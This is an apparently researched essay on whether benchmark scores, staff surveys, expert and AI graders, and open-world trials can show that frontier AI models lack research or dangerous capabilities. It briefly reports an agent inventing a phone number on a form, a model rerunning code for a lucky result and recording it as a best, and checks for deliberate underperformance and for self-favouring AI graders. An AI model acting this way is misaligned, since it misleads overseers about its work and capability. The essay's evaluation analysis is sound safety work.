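| Choosing a question | The contest organisers, task designers or paper authors have chosen it |
| Judging whether a result matters | A higher score is always better, and conference reviewers had already selected the papers in PaperBench |
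| Working towards a vague aim | A number or a checklist defines success |
| Dividing scarce computing power between projects | Each attempt has its own allowance, and no other project competes for it |

An agent does make small decisions of these kinds. In one RE-Bench task, for example, it has to work out from small experiments which settings would suit a much larger training run. But a wrong answer only lowers the agent's score, whereas a research director who backs the wrong training run can waste a large part of a company's computing budget.

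METR has begun to test some of what the benchmarks omit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The weight of the first result depends on how often the same staff would find a colleague's design useful. Models are probably weak at these tasks because developers train them by rewarding success, which is hard to do when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm.

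OpenAI describes its own work similarly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

The benchmarks are easier than research because they leave out these decisions. Their scores can also be too high or too low, as studies of software tasks show.

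### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would accept

METR has twice compared automatic scores with human review. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. In 38% of runs, the model's proposed change passed all the tests that the original human author had written. METR's staff then examined 15 proposed changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without further work.

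Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so only those four are evidence of false passes. The main function of one did not work correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours people took on average to do the tasks. A patch that nobody would accept as written can therefore still save time, which matters for claims about whether AI speeds up work.

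The second study, from March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests that check whether its patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the 265 patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

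METR based the adjustment on 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers reviewed these as well as the models' patches, without being told who had written any of them, and accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treated that rate as full marks, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%. Without the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were a third to a half of their automatic scores. Some of that gap comes from disagreement between maintainers, which would affect anyone's patches. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because with 47 patches the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%.

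The comparison between people and models was also unequal, because a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it, but the models had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions. These faults matter less in AI research, where somebody may run code once and throw it away. Rejections of patches that didn't solve the problem are more relevant.

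### Tests that reject correct repairs

METR also checked for false fails, the more serious error for an inability claim. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one problem (3.7%). A sample of 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

OpenAI found far more faults by reviewing problems that were likely to have them. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these problems. In an earlier clean-up in 2024, three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500 in the set.

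The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a particular implementation. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one human developer's patch had fixed three bugs, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

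The 59.4% of audited problems found to be faulty amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which means the model failed about 95 problems. If those include all 82 faulty ones, about six in seven of its failures are not evidence about its ability.

The share was probably lower, because some of the answers were in the models' training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's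 release notes. If the best model also passed 31 of the faulty problems, about half of its failures would still be on faulty ones. A model that has memorized such details can pass a faulty test that a capable programmer would fail, so the score may depend more on a model's training data than on how well it programs.

METR's 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% are compatible because they measure different things. METR checked whether maintainers would have accepted particular patches that had failed the tests, including those from much weaker models, whose patches fail mostly because the code is wrong. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and only on problems that were difficult for a fairly strong model.

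### When no failures are left

When these benchmarks were new, a low score was reasonable evidence against the automation of research. Machine-learning projects involve writing code, running it and finding out why it failed. An agent that could not do this for a few hours with a clear goal and a score to guide it was unlikely to do it for months without them. A human partner could not easily make up for this weakness, because a researcher who still does most of the programming saves little time.

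Even middling scores were reassuring at first. In early 2025, the best models solved 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In a METR trial at that time, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A year later, newer models did seem to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR could no longer measure the effect reliably with the same kind of trial, because many developers did not want to work without AI.

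By then, few tasks remained that models still failed. In April, Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made the model's limit difficult to determine. On the forum LessWrong, wunan pointed to a system card in which Anthropic described all its AI research tests as close to saturation. Anthropic has since stopped running its older automated suites. High scores on such tests do not show that a model can do research, but without a failing score, a developer can't use the tests to support an inability claim.

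Developers can still find failures in their own daily work. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures in its second report titled *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

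These figures are far below what benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolation is rough, and companies may give their agents messier tasks than METR does, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the gap is large enough to show that a model can do extremely well on benchmarks and still fail many ordinary research tasks.

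A 75% failure rate on inference code is decent evidence that OpenAI's agents could not run its research alone. It is much weaker evidence that they cannot accelerate the research, because people can do the inference work and give the agents tasks that suit them. METR (2026) made a related objection in its May review of a risk report by Anthropic. It criticised the company's use of a staff survey and added that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

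### Anthropic speeds up and Google does not

The most direct evidence about acceleration is how fast a company's models improve once its researchers use AI heavily. Two reports from late 2026 measured this and got different results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth rate as 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from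 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

Google DeepMind assessed itself in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, and found no significant speed-up. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, would be hard to tell from no speed-up, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also benefit more from AI than Google does. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating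 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

METR's estimate also depends heavily on gradable tasks. An index of benchmark scores can start growing twice as fast because models are improving faster at tasks a program can check, even if their judgement improves no faster than before. METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) dropped this qualification in its summary and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

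METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most relevant to whether poor judgement holds research back, but according to Mowshowitz, the analysis behind it was redacted.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also examined the claim Anthropic had made before the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research. Anthropic may therefore have been wrong about whether its models had crossed its own threshold, even though it had far more information than any benchmark provides.

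### Can AI speed up research without good judgement?

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its acceleration from AI was well short of a sustained doubling, and that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". A calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, shows that the second statement may offer little reassurance even if it is true. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this would produce if AI helped only with code.

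The answer depends on how well code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time, researchers could only double the time they spend on everything else, so they could complete at most twice as many projects and use at most twice as much code. If Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code and most of it was useful, the proportions cannot be fixed.

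A standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, allows some substitution. In this model, researchers' output rises by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of their time. That gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa also tried a more general model in which substitution can be easier or harder, and the answer hardly changed:

| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Speed-up in coding per hour needed to produce eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in researchers' output |
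|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (with difficulty) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easily) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In machine learning, code that takes little effort to write can plausibly replace part of the judgement needed to choose between ideas. A researcher who isn't sure which of five ideas is best can test all five. This works only if there is enough computing power for all five experiments and someone can recognise a good result.

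The calculation's weakest assumption is that the new code is as valuable as the old. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, patches were perhaps 1.8 times as long when developers could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. After correcting for that, and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, Kwa gets an increase in output of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also be writing programs that contribute little and that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

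When a company's researchers work faster, its overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how AI affects research speed, in which overall progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. If researchers produce 2.83 times as much, progress is then 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would require them to produce about 3.5 times as much. This may explain how Anthropic could truthfully report less than a doubling in the pace of progress while its researchers were producing more than twice as much.

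Kwa's July figure of 1.77 is close to what METR found in November. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both numbers are very uncertain and measure different things. But both suggest that AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions and judge the results.

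A model's weak judgement is therefore strong evidence that it cannot yet run a research programme without people, but poor evidence that it cannot accelerate one, because the researchers who use it supply the judgement. Google DeepMind's finding suggests that pairing researchers with a model does not guarantee a speed-up. Whether research speeds up depends partly on the company's staff, its computing power and how it organises the work, and a test of the model alone cannot measure these.

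## Can expert judgement or open-ended tests support an inability claim instead?

When a model passes automatically scored tests, a developer who still thinks it is not dangerous has to argue from other evidence. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its automated research tests were saturated. On one set of scaled-down research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and the model scored 0.61. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them believed better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

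### Sixteen employees

At first, only 11 of the 16 said that such a replacement was unlikely. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Several of them had given answers that were hard to reconcile, for example that the model could replace a researcher but probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, considered the model less capable than they had first said.

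Anthropic had set no passing mark in advance. It said only that it would expect a model with this ability to get many affirmative answers from staff in most parts of the company. It also called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing that report reduced the harm a wrong answer could do.

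Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a 10% chance that the model has the ability is enough to require the stronger safeguards, because the developer has to rule the ability out, not just consider it unlikely.

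METR also thought the wording might have influenced the answers. The survey stated that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the mistake would have gone unnoticed. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well, because the developers in its early-2025 trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

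METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is good evidence, but a developer does not have it when deciding whether to release a model.

### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by disclosing the missing answer and saying that the survey had assumed only "modest" scaffolding improvements. Neither correction would fix the problem with the 50% option.

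In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had in February, but it did not do so this time. It concluded that the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being a replacement. He is right, because evidence supports an inability claim only if a capable model would be much less likely to produce it. Nobody knows how 18 employees would answer about a model that could do a junior colleague's job, and it seems possible that only five would put the chance at 50% or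 more.

By then, the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic relied most on its daily experience of using the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to outsiders. It also considered whether the model could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers, and called this unlikely by default. METR said the February argument had missed this possibility.

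*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, says the company's next report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic still used some scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, on which Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and a newer model for internal use scored 62.8%. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

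### Open-world evaluations

The experience that Anthropic's staff relied on came from ordinary work that nobody had designed as a test. A more deliberate approach is to give a system one real project and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, define open-world evaluations as long, messy, real-world tasks that people assess by examining a few runs in detail. They list five typical features, none of which is decisive:

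- The system works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many interdependent steps.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in when the system meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- Assessors rely mainly on the records of what the system did, not on a total score.

In one open-ended test, Anthropic had Claude manage a small office shop. In another, which cost about $20,000, Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

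Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate what a system can do because any task precise enough to score is also precise enough to train on. Benchmarks also leave out much of the confusion of real work. But they can understate ability too. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots) or reaches a limit on how often it can use a service. A person can clear such obstacles in one long run but not in hundreds of short ones. Testers also cannot spend $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks, so they give the agent a smaller budget for each. And a benchmark usually reports average performance, while an inability claim depends on the best performance someone could get from the system. All of these understatements can make an inability claim wrong, and open-world evaluations can reduce them.

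### An agent publishes an app

In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They mainly wanted to see how it handled the paperwork, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's questionnaires. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

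People had to step in five times. Four were unavoidable, either because Apple's policy requires a person or because the software running the agent had crashed. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the team had already given it. After asking for help, it found another stored key and carried on without logging in. An automatic test might have recorded the crash as a failure and ended there.

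The records also showed faults that the successful result hid. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent invented one. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple approved it anyway, so the store's approval was a poor test of quality. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of that, and checking whether Apple had replied accounted for almost all the rest. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

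Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were testing it. They reasoned that this mattered little for a test of ability, because an agent that succeeds has the ability whether or not it knows about the test. But this argument applies only to successes. If the agent had failed, the test could not have ruled out that it was holding back.

### One success and ten failures

One genuine success refutes the claim that a system cannot do a task, even if the system is unreliable. A single failure is compatible with almost any success rate below 100%. For example, a system with a 90% success rate has a 10% chance of failing its first attempt.

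Repeated failures strengthen an inability claim, but slowly. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate consistent with *n* failures at 95% confidence, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten failures, that rate is about 26%.

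| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Cost at $1,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1,000 |
| 3 | 63% | $3,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $10,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $30,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $299,000 |

The 26% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But a system at that limit would be a serious danger, because an attacker who also made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

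Open-world evaluations usually involve one or a few attempts, so by this count their failures establish very little. Lowering the limit on the success rate to 1% would cost about $300,000 for a task as expensive as the app trial and about $6 million for one like the C compiler. More attempts also don't help if they all share a flaw, such as a missing tool that an attacker would have. And the limit applies only to the task tested, so 299 failures to publish an app would not show that the agent could not run a shop.

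Each failure enters these figures only as a zero. Someone who reads the records of ten failures can often learn more than they would from the count alone, but different readers may reach different conclusions.

### How well do expert graders agree?

Enthusiasts and critics judged the C compiler by different standards. According to Kapoor and colleagues, enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics saw a program well short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that testers state beforehand what ability they are measuring and what a success would imply.

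METR's study of code patches comes closer to measuring agreement. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so they disagreed with an earlier expert decision about a third of the time. A research project or a plan for a biological experiment is larger than those patches and would give experts more to disagree about. The three specialists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons disagreed widely.

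When experts disagree, the rule for combining their verdicts can decide the result. Suppose each expert accepts sound work 68% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule for passing | How often sound work fails |
|---|---|
| One expert decides | 32% |
| At least two of three must accept | 24% |
| All three must accept | 69% |
| Any one of three is enough | 3% |

Real experts often misjudge the same features of a piece of work, so the true differences would be smaller. Still, a developer that counts a success only when experts broadly agree is more likely to fail work that should pass. In a trial with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had 20 biologists with doctorates write plans for novel biological work, half with the model and half with only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic was reassured that experts had not "broadly judged" any single plan to be highly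 creative or likely to succeed. For an inability claim, it would be more cautious to examine closely any plan that even one qualified grader thought would work.

Trials with expert graders are also difficult to repeat under the same conditions. In another of Anthropic's trials, experts used a model to write a procedure for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. The average was 8.4 for participants who had two days with Claude Opus 4, 5.6 for those who had four days with Opus 4.5, and 6.6 for those who had three days with Opus 4.6. The more time participants had, the fewer critical failures there were on average. Anthropic acknowledged that the time limits might explain some of the differences. They may explain most of them, in which case the trial is weak evidence of how the models compare, including whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than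 Opus 4.5.

### Who chooses the judges

For the February survey, Anthropic wrote the question, chose the respondents from its own employees and decided whom to ask again. Each of these choices could have shifted the result, and outsiders could not check the conversations that changed it, though none of this shows that anyone answered dishonestly. According to Mowshowitz, Peter Barnett, whose doubts about upper limits on ability were discussed earlier, thought that relying on the survey violated the spirit of the company's original safety policy.

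Choosing the survey's participants was difficult even without a conflict of interest. Anthropic included people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But Anthropic acknowledged that people who have used a model less may not know what it can do. Their answers could then understate the model's abilities because of their own inexperience.

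A developer can also change the standard that the judges' scores have to meet. In the virus trial, Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of increasing ability. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. This did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. But two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold if the scoring was unchanged. The new threshold may be the better one, since a procedure with four critical failures is unlikely to work. But judged tests offer many opportunities for such changes, and a reader cannot easily tell whether a change is a correction or just convenient for the developer.

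Outside reviewers have their own conflict of interest, because they depend on the developer for access. METR reviewed the February report under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. Suppressing the review would have attracted notice, because METR was free to say publicly that it was under way. METR wants to remove the general veto from future reviews. As long as a developer has one, readers see only the criticism it has allowed.

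### AI graders

A record of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than any expert can read. AI graders can search all of it and cost much less than specialists. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade, but Kapoor and colleagues note that its reported results usually come from a version graded by a language model. That version works much more like an ordinary benchmark.

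Anthropic used Claude to check its tests of Opus 4.6, and Claude found grading failures and cases where the model had broken the rules of a task. But an AI grader may favour the model it is grading or share its blind spots. Anthropic tested for favouritism by labelling the same transcripts as the work of Claude or of another model, and found only a small bias. Mowshowitz points out that Claude might recognise its own work without a label, in which case the test would not detect the bias.

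Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look through 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. A researcher reviewed everything it flagged and found no explicit case. Anthropic thought the check could still miss subtle underperformance if the model never mentioned it. An AI grader is therefore more useful for finding failures that should not count than for confirming that the remaining failures show inability.

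### What an expert can learn from a failure

Before Mythos Preview's release, outside testers gave it a machine-learning problem with no published solution. Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights needed to solve it, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Neither model finished the task, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for both. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement the four insights. They also reported that Mythos Preview had run short of time. A developer who knew only that both models had failed would have missed Mythos Preview's progress and the reason to expect more.

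Experts can also identify what caused a failure, which may weaken an inability claim. Several of the staff in the February survey thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for an entry-level researcher's work but was held back by its tools and its grasp of context. One of the automated tests supports their view. The model made a piece of code run at best 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffolding, and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Although staff expected the other problems to take significant effort to fix, missing tools are a much less secure barrier than missing ability.

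Other causes are more reassuring. Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures to explain why it did not consider the model a substitute for its researchers. In one, a user asked whether Anthropic's own software accepts two messages in a row from the same person. The model confidently gave two contradictory explanations before the user asked it to run a simple test, which settled the question. In another, after optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such result as a new best. A researcher can see that this is bad science, but a program that checked only the best time would have counted it as progress.

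Anthropic chose these examples from internal reports of problems, so they were bound to be failures, and it gave no comparable examples of mistakes by its human researchers. But it also reported something no score could show, that several employees had been working full-time on such faults for months and that the company did not believe more feedback or better elicitation would generally fix them. If that is correct, an outsider with the same model would probably not overcome them either. The argument holds only until Anthropic trains a model without those faults, which is what the employees were trying to do.

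## How can an inability claim that rests on gradable tasks be made stronger?

Experts are too scarce and disagree too often to replace automatic scoring, so inability claims will still depend partly on tasks that a program scores. Developers can strengthen these claims in several ways, each of which addresses a different weakness.

### Write down the steps nobody tested

A report that lists only test results leaves out the steps of an attack that have no test. A developer can fix this by listing every step in the risk model, recording how testers scored each one they tested, and assuming that the system succeeds at the rest. For example, if the risk model describes a criminal using an AI system to steal a company's data, the list would include every step of the theft, even those with no test.

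| Step | How testers scored it | Test result | Success rate to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a company worth attacking | Not tested | None | 100% |
| 2. Trick an employee out of a password | Not tested | None | 100% |
| 3. Exploit a flaw in an internal server | A program checked for a flag | 10% | 10% |
| 4. Take over the machine that holds the data | A program checked for a flag | 20% | 20% |
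| 5. Copy the data out without setting off an alarm | Not tested | None | 100% |

If the theft requires all five steps, and results at steps 3 and 4 are independent, the chance of completing it is at most 0.1 × 0.2, or 2% per attempt. A developer who guessed 30% for each of the three untested steps would get 0.05%, and the whole reduction would come from those guesses. Over 50 independent attempts, the first figure gives the criminal a 64% chance of at least one success, and the second gives 3%.

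Even 2% may be too low, because the system will complete 10% of attempts if it always succeeds at step 4 on the networks where it succeeded at step 3. The table also doesn't show whether the necessity condition holds. A criminal who buys a password for the machine that holds the data can skip steps 3 and 4, and then the low scores on those steps don't limit the overall success rate.

Assuming success on the untested steps is reasonable when the criminal could do them without the system, but it makes the claim fragile. If the next model scores 90% on both tested steps, the limit rises to 81%, even if no model can fool an employee. The table then shows where expert judging would help. If a judged trial found a 5% success rate at step 2, the limit would fall to 4%.

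Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a similar breakdown in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split nine kinds of attack into steps, all of which the attacker must complete, and estimated how AI changes the chance of success at each. They set some steps at 100%, mainly to avoid counting the same difficulty twice. They considered two dozen benchmarks and ruled out the unsuitable ones, including any that a language model scores. For steps without a suitable benchmark, such as deceiving people, they extrapolated from scores on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Their estimate of how well AI helps to deceive an employee can therefore depend on how well AI solves hacking tasks. They acknowledge this limitation and advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

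Google DeepMind has also organised its tests by the stages of an attack. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) studied over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified the stages that are hardest for attackers, and chose 50 challenges to test them. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills, but only 6% of those on exploiting flaws. A developer who tested only exploitation, the most common subject of such tests, would have missed the skills the model was better at. But all 50 challenges end in a flag that can be checked automatically. The framework includes phishing among its seven attack types, yet none of the three kinds of challenge the paper describes is about deceiving a person.

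### Check the proxies against the whole task

Researchers also need to check that the tests measure the listed steps properly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Michiel Bakker and two colleagues at MIT, proposes a way to do this. Researchers would rate each task numerically on features such as its complexity, the biology it requires and how easily others could detect it. A formula would turn two tasks' ratings into a similarity score. Researchers would first check that a harmless proxy passed the R² threshold of 0.25 on similar tasks, and only then use it to predict results on less similar ones, such as the dangerous task.

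That bar is too low for a safety claim. Suppose models' scores on the dangerous task have a standard deviation of 20 points. The typical error in predicting those scores from the proxy is proportional to √(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.25 reduces it only to about 17 points. If errors are normally distributed, a model predicted to score 20 points below the danger level still has a 12% chance of being above it. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an R² of about 0.82. The paper's appendix recommends an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by only 3%.

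R² also treats overestimates and underestimates of ability alike, but only underestimates, where a capable system does badly on the proxy, can make an inability claim wrong. A more useful check would be to count how many systems that can do the whole task fail the proxy. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% do, testers would need 59 such systems, all passing. There are probably not 59 independent systems to test, and Kimi K3, which completed a simulated network attack but never reached the top stage of ExploitBench, would count as a failure.

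Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a formula that would forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would then run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a limit. There is currently little data to fit such a formula. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine earlier uplift results, and only one has public data.

Nobody can measure how well people make a real biological weapon with AI, so researchers can validate a proxy only against other harmless tasks. The inference from those tasks to the dangerous one depends on the similarity score. In the paper's worked example, a proxy has an 88% chance of being valid, but that figure is calculated from illustrative numbers.

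### Run a full trial twice a year

The six-monthly trials that Righetti proposed in his article for METR would supply some of the missing results. If the models in a trial scored 45% on a question set and gave novices no large benefit, a later model that scored 45% would probably give none either, but the trial would be weak evidence about a model that scored 70%.

This calibration goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that pace, the length grows 2.4-fold between trials held six months apart. Righetti mentions a possible remedy, a continuous trial that new participants join as new models come out.

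A trial also has to be large enough to detect the effect that matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. In the laboratory trial that Righetti helped run, 6.6% of the group without AI completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 53 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase from that rate, and this one had more. It would need about 525 in each group to detect a doubling, almost seven times as many as it had. Running the larger trial would mean providing laboratory places and supervision for nearly a thousand more novices for eight weeks.

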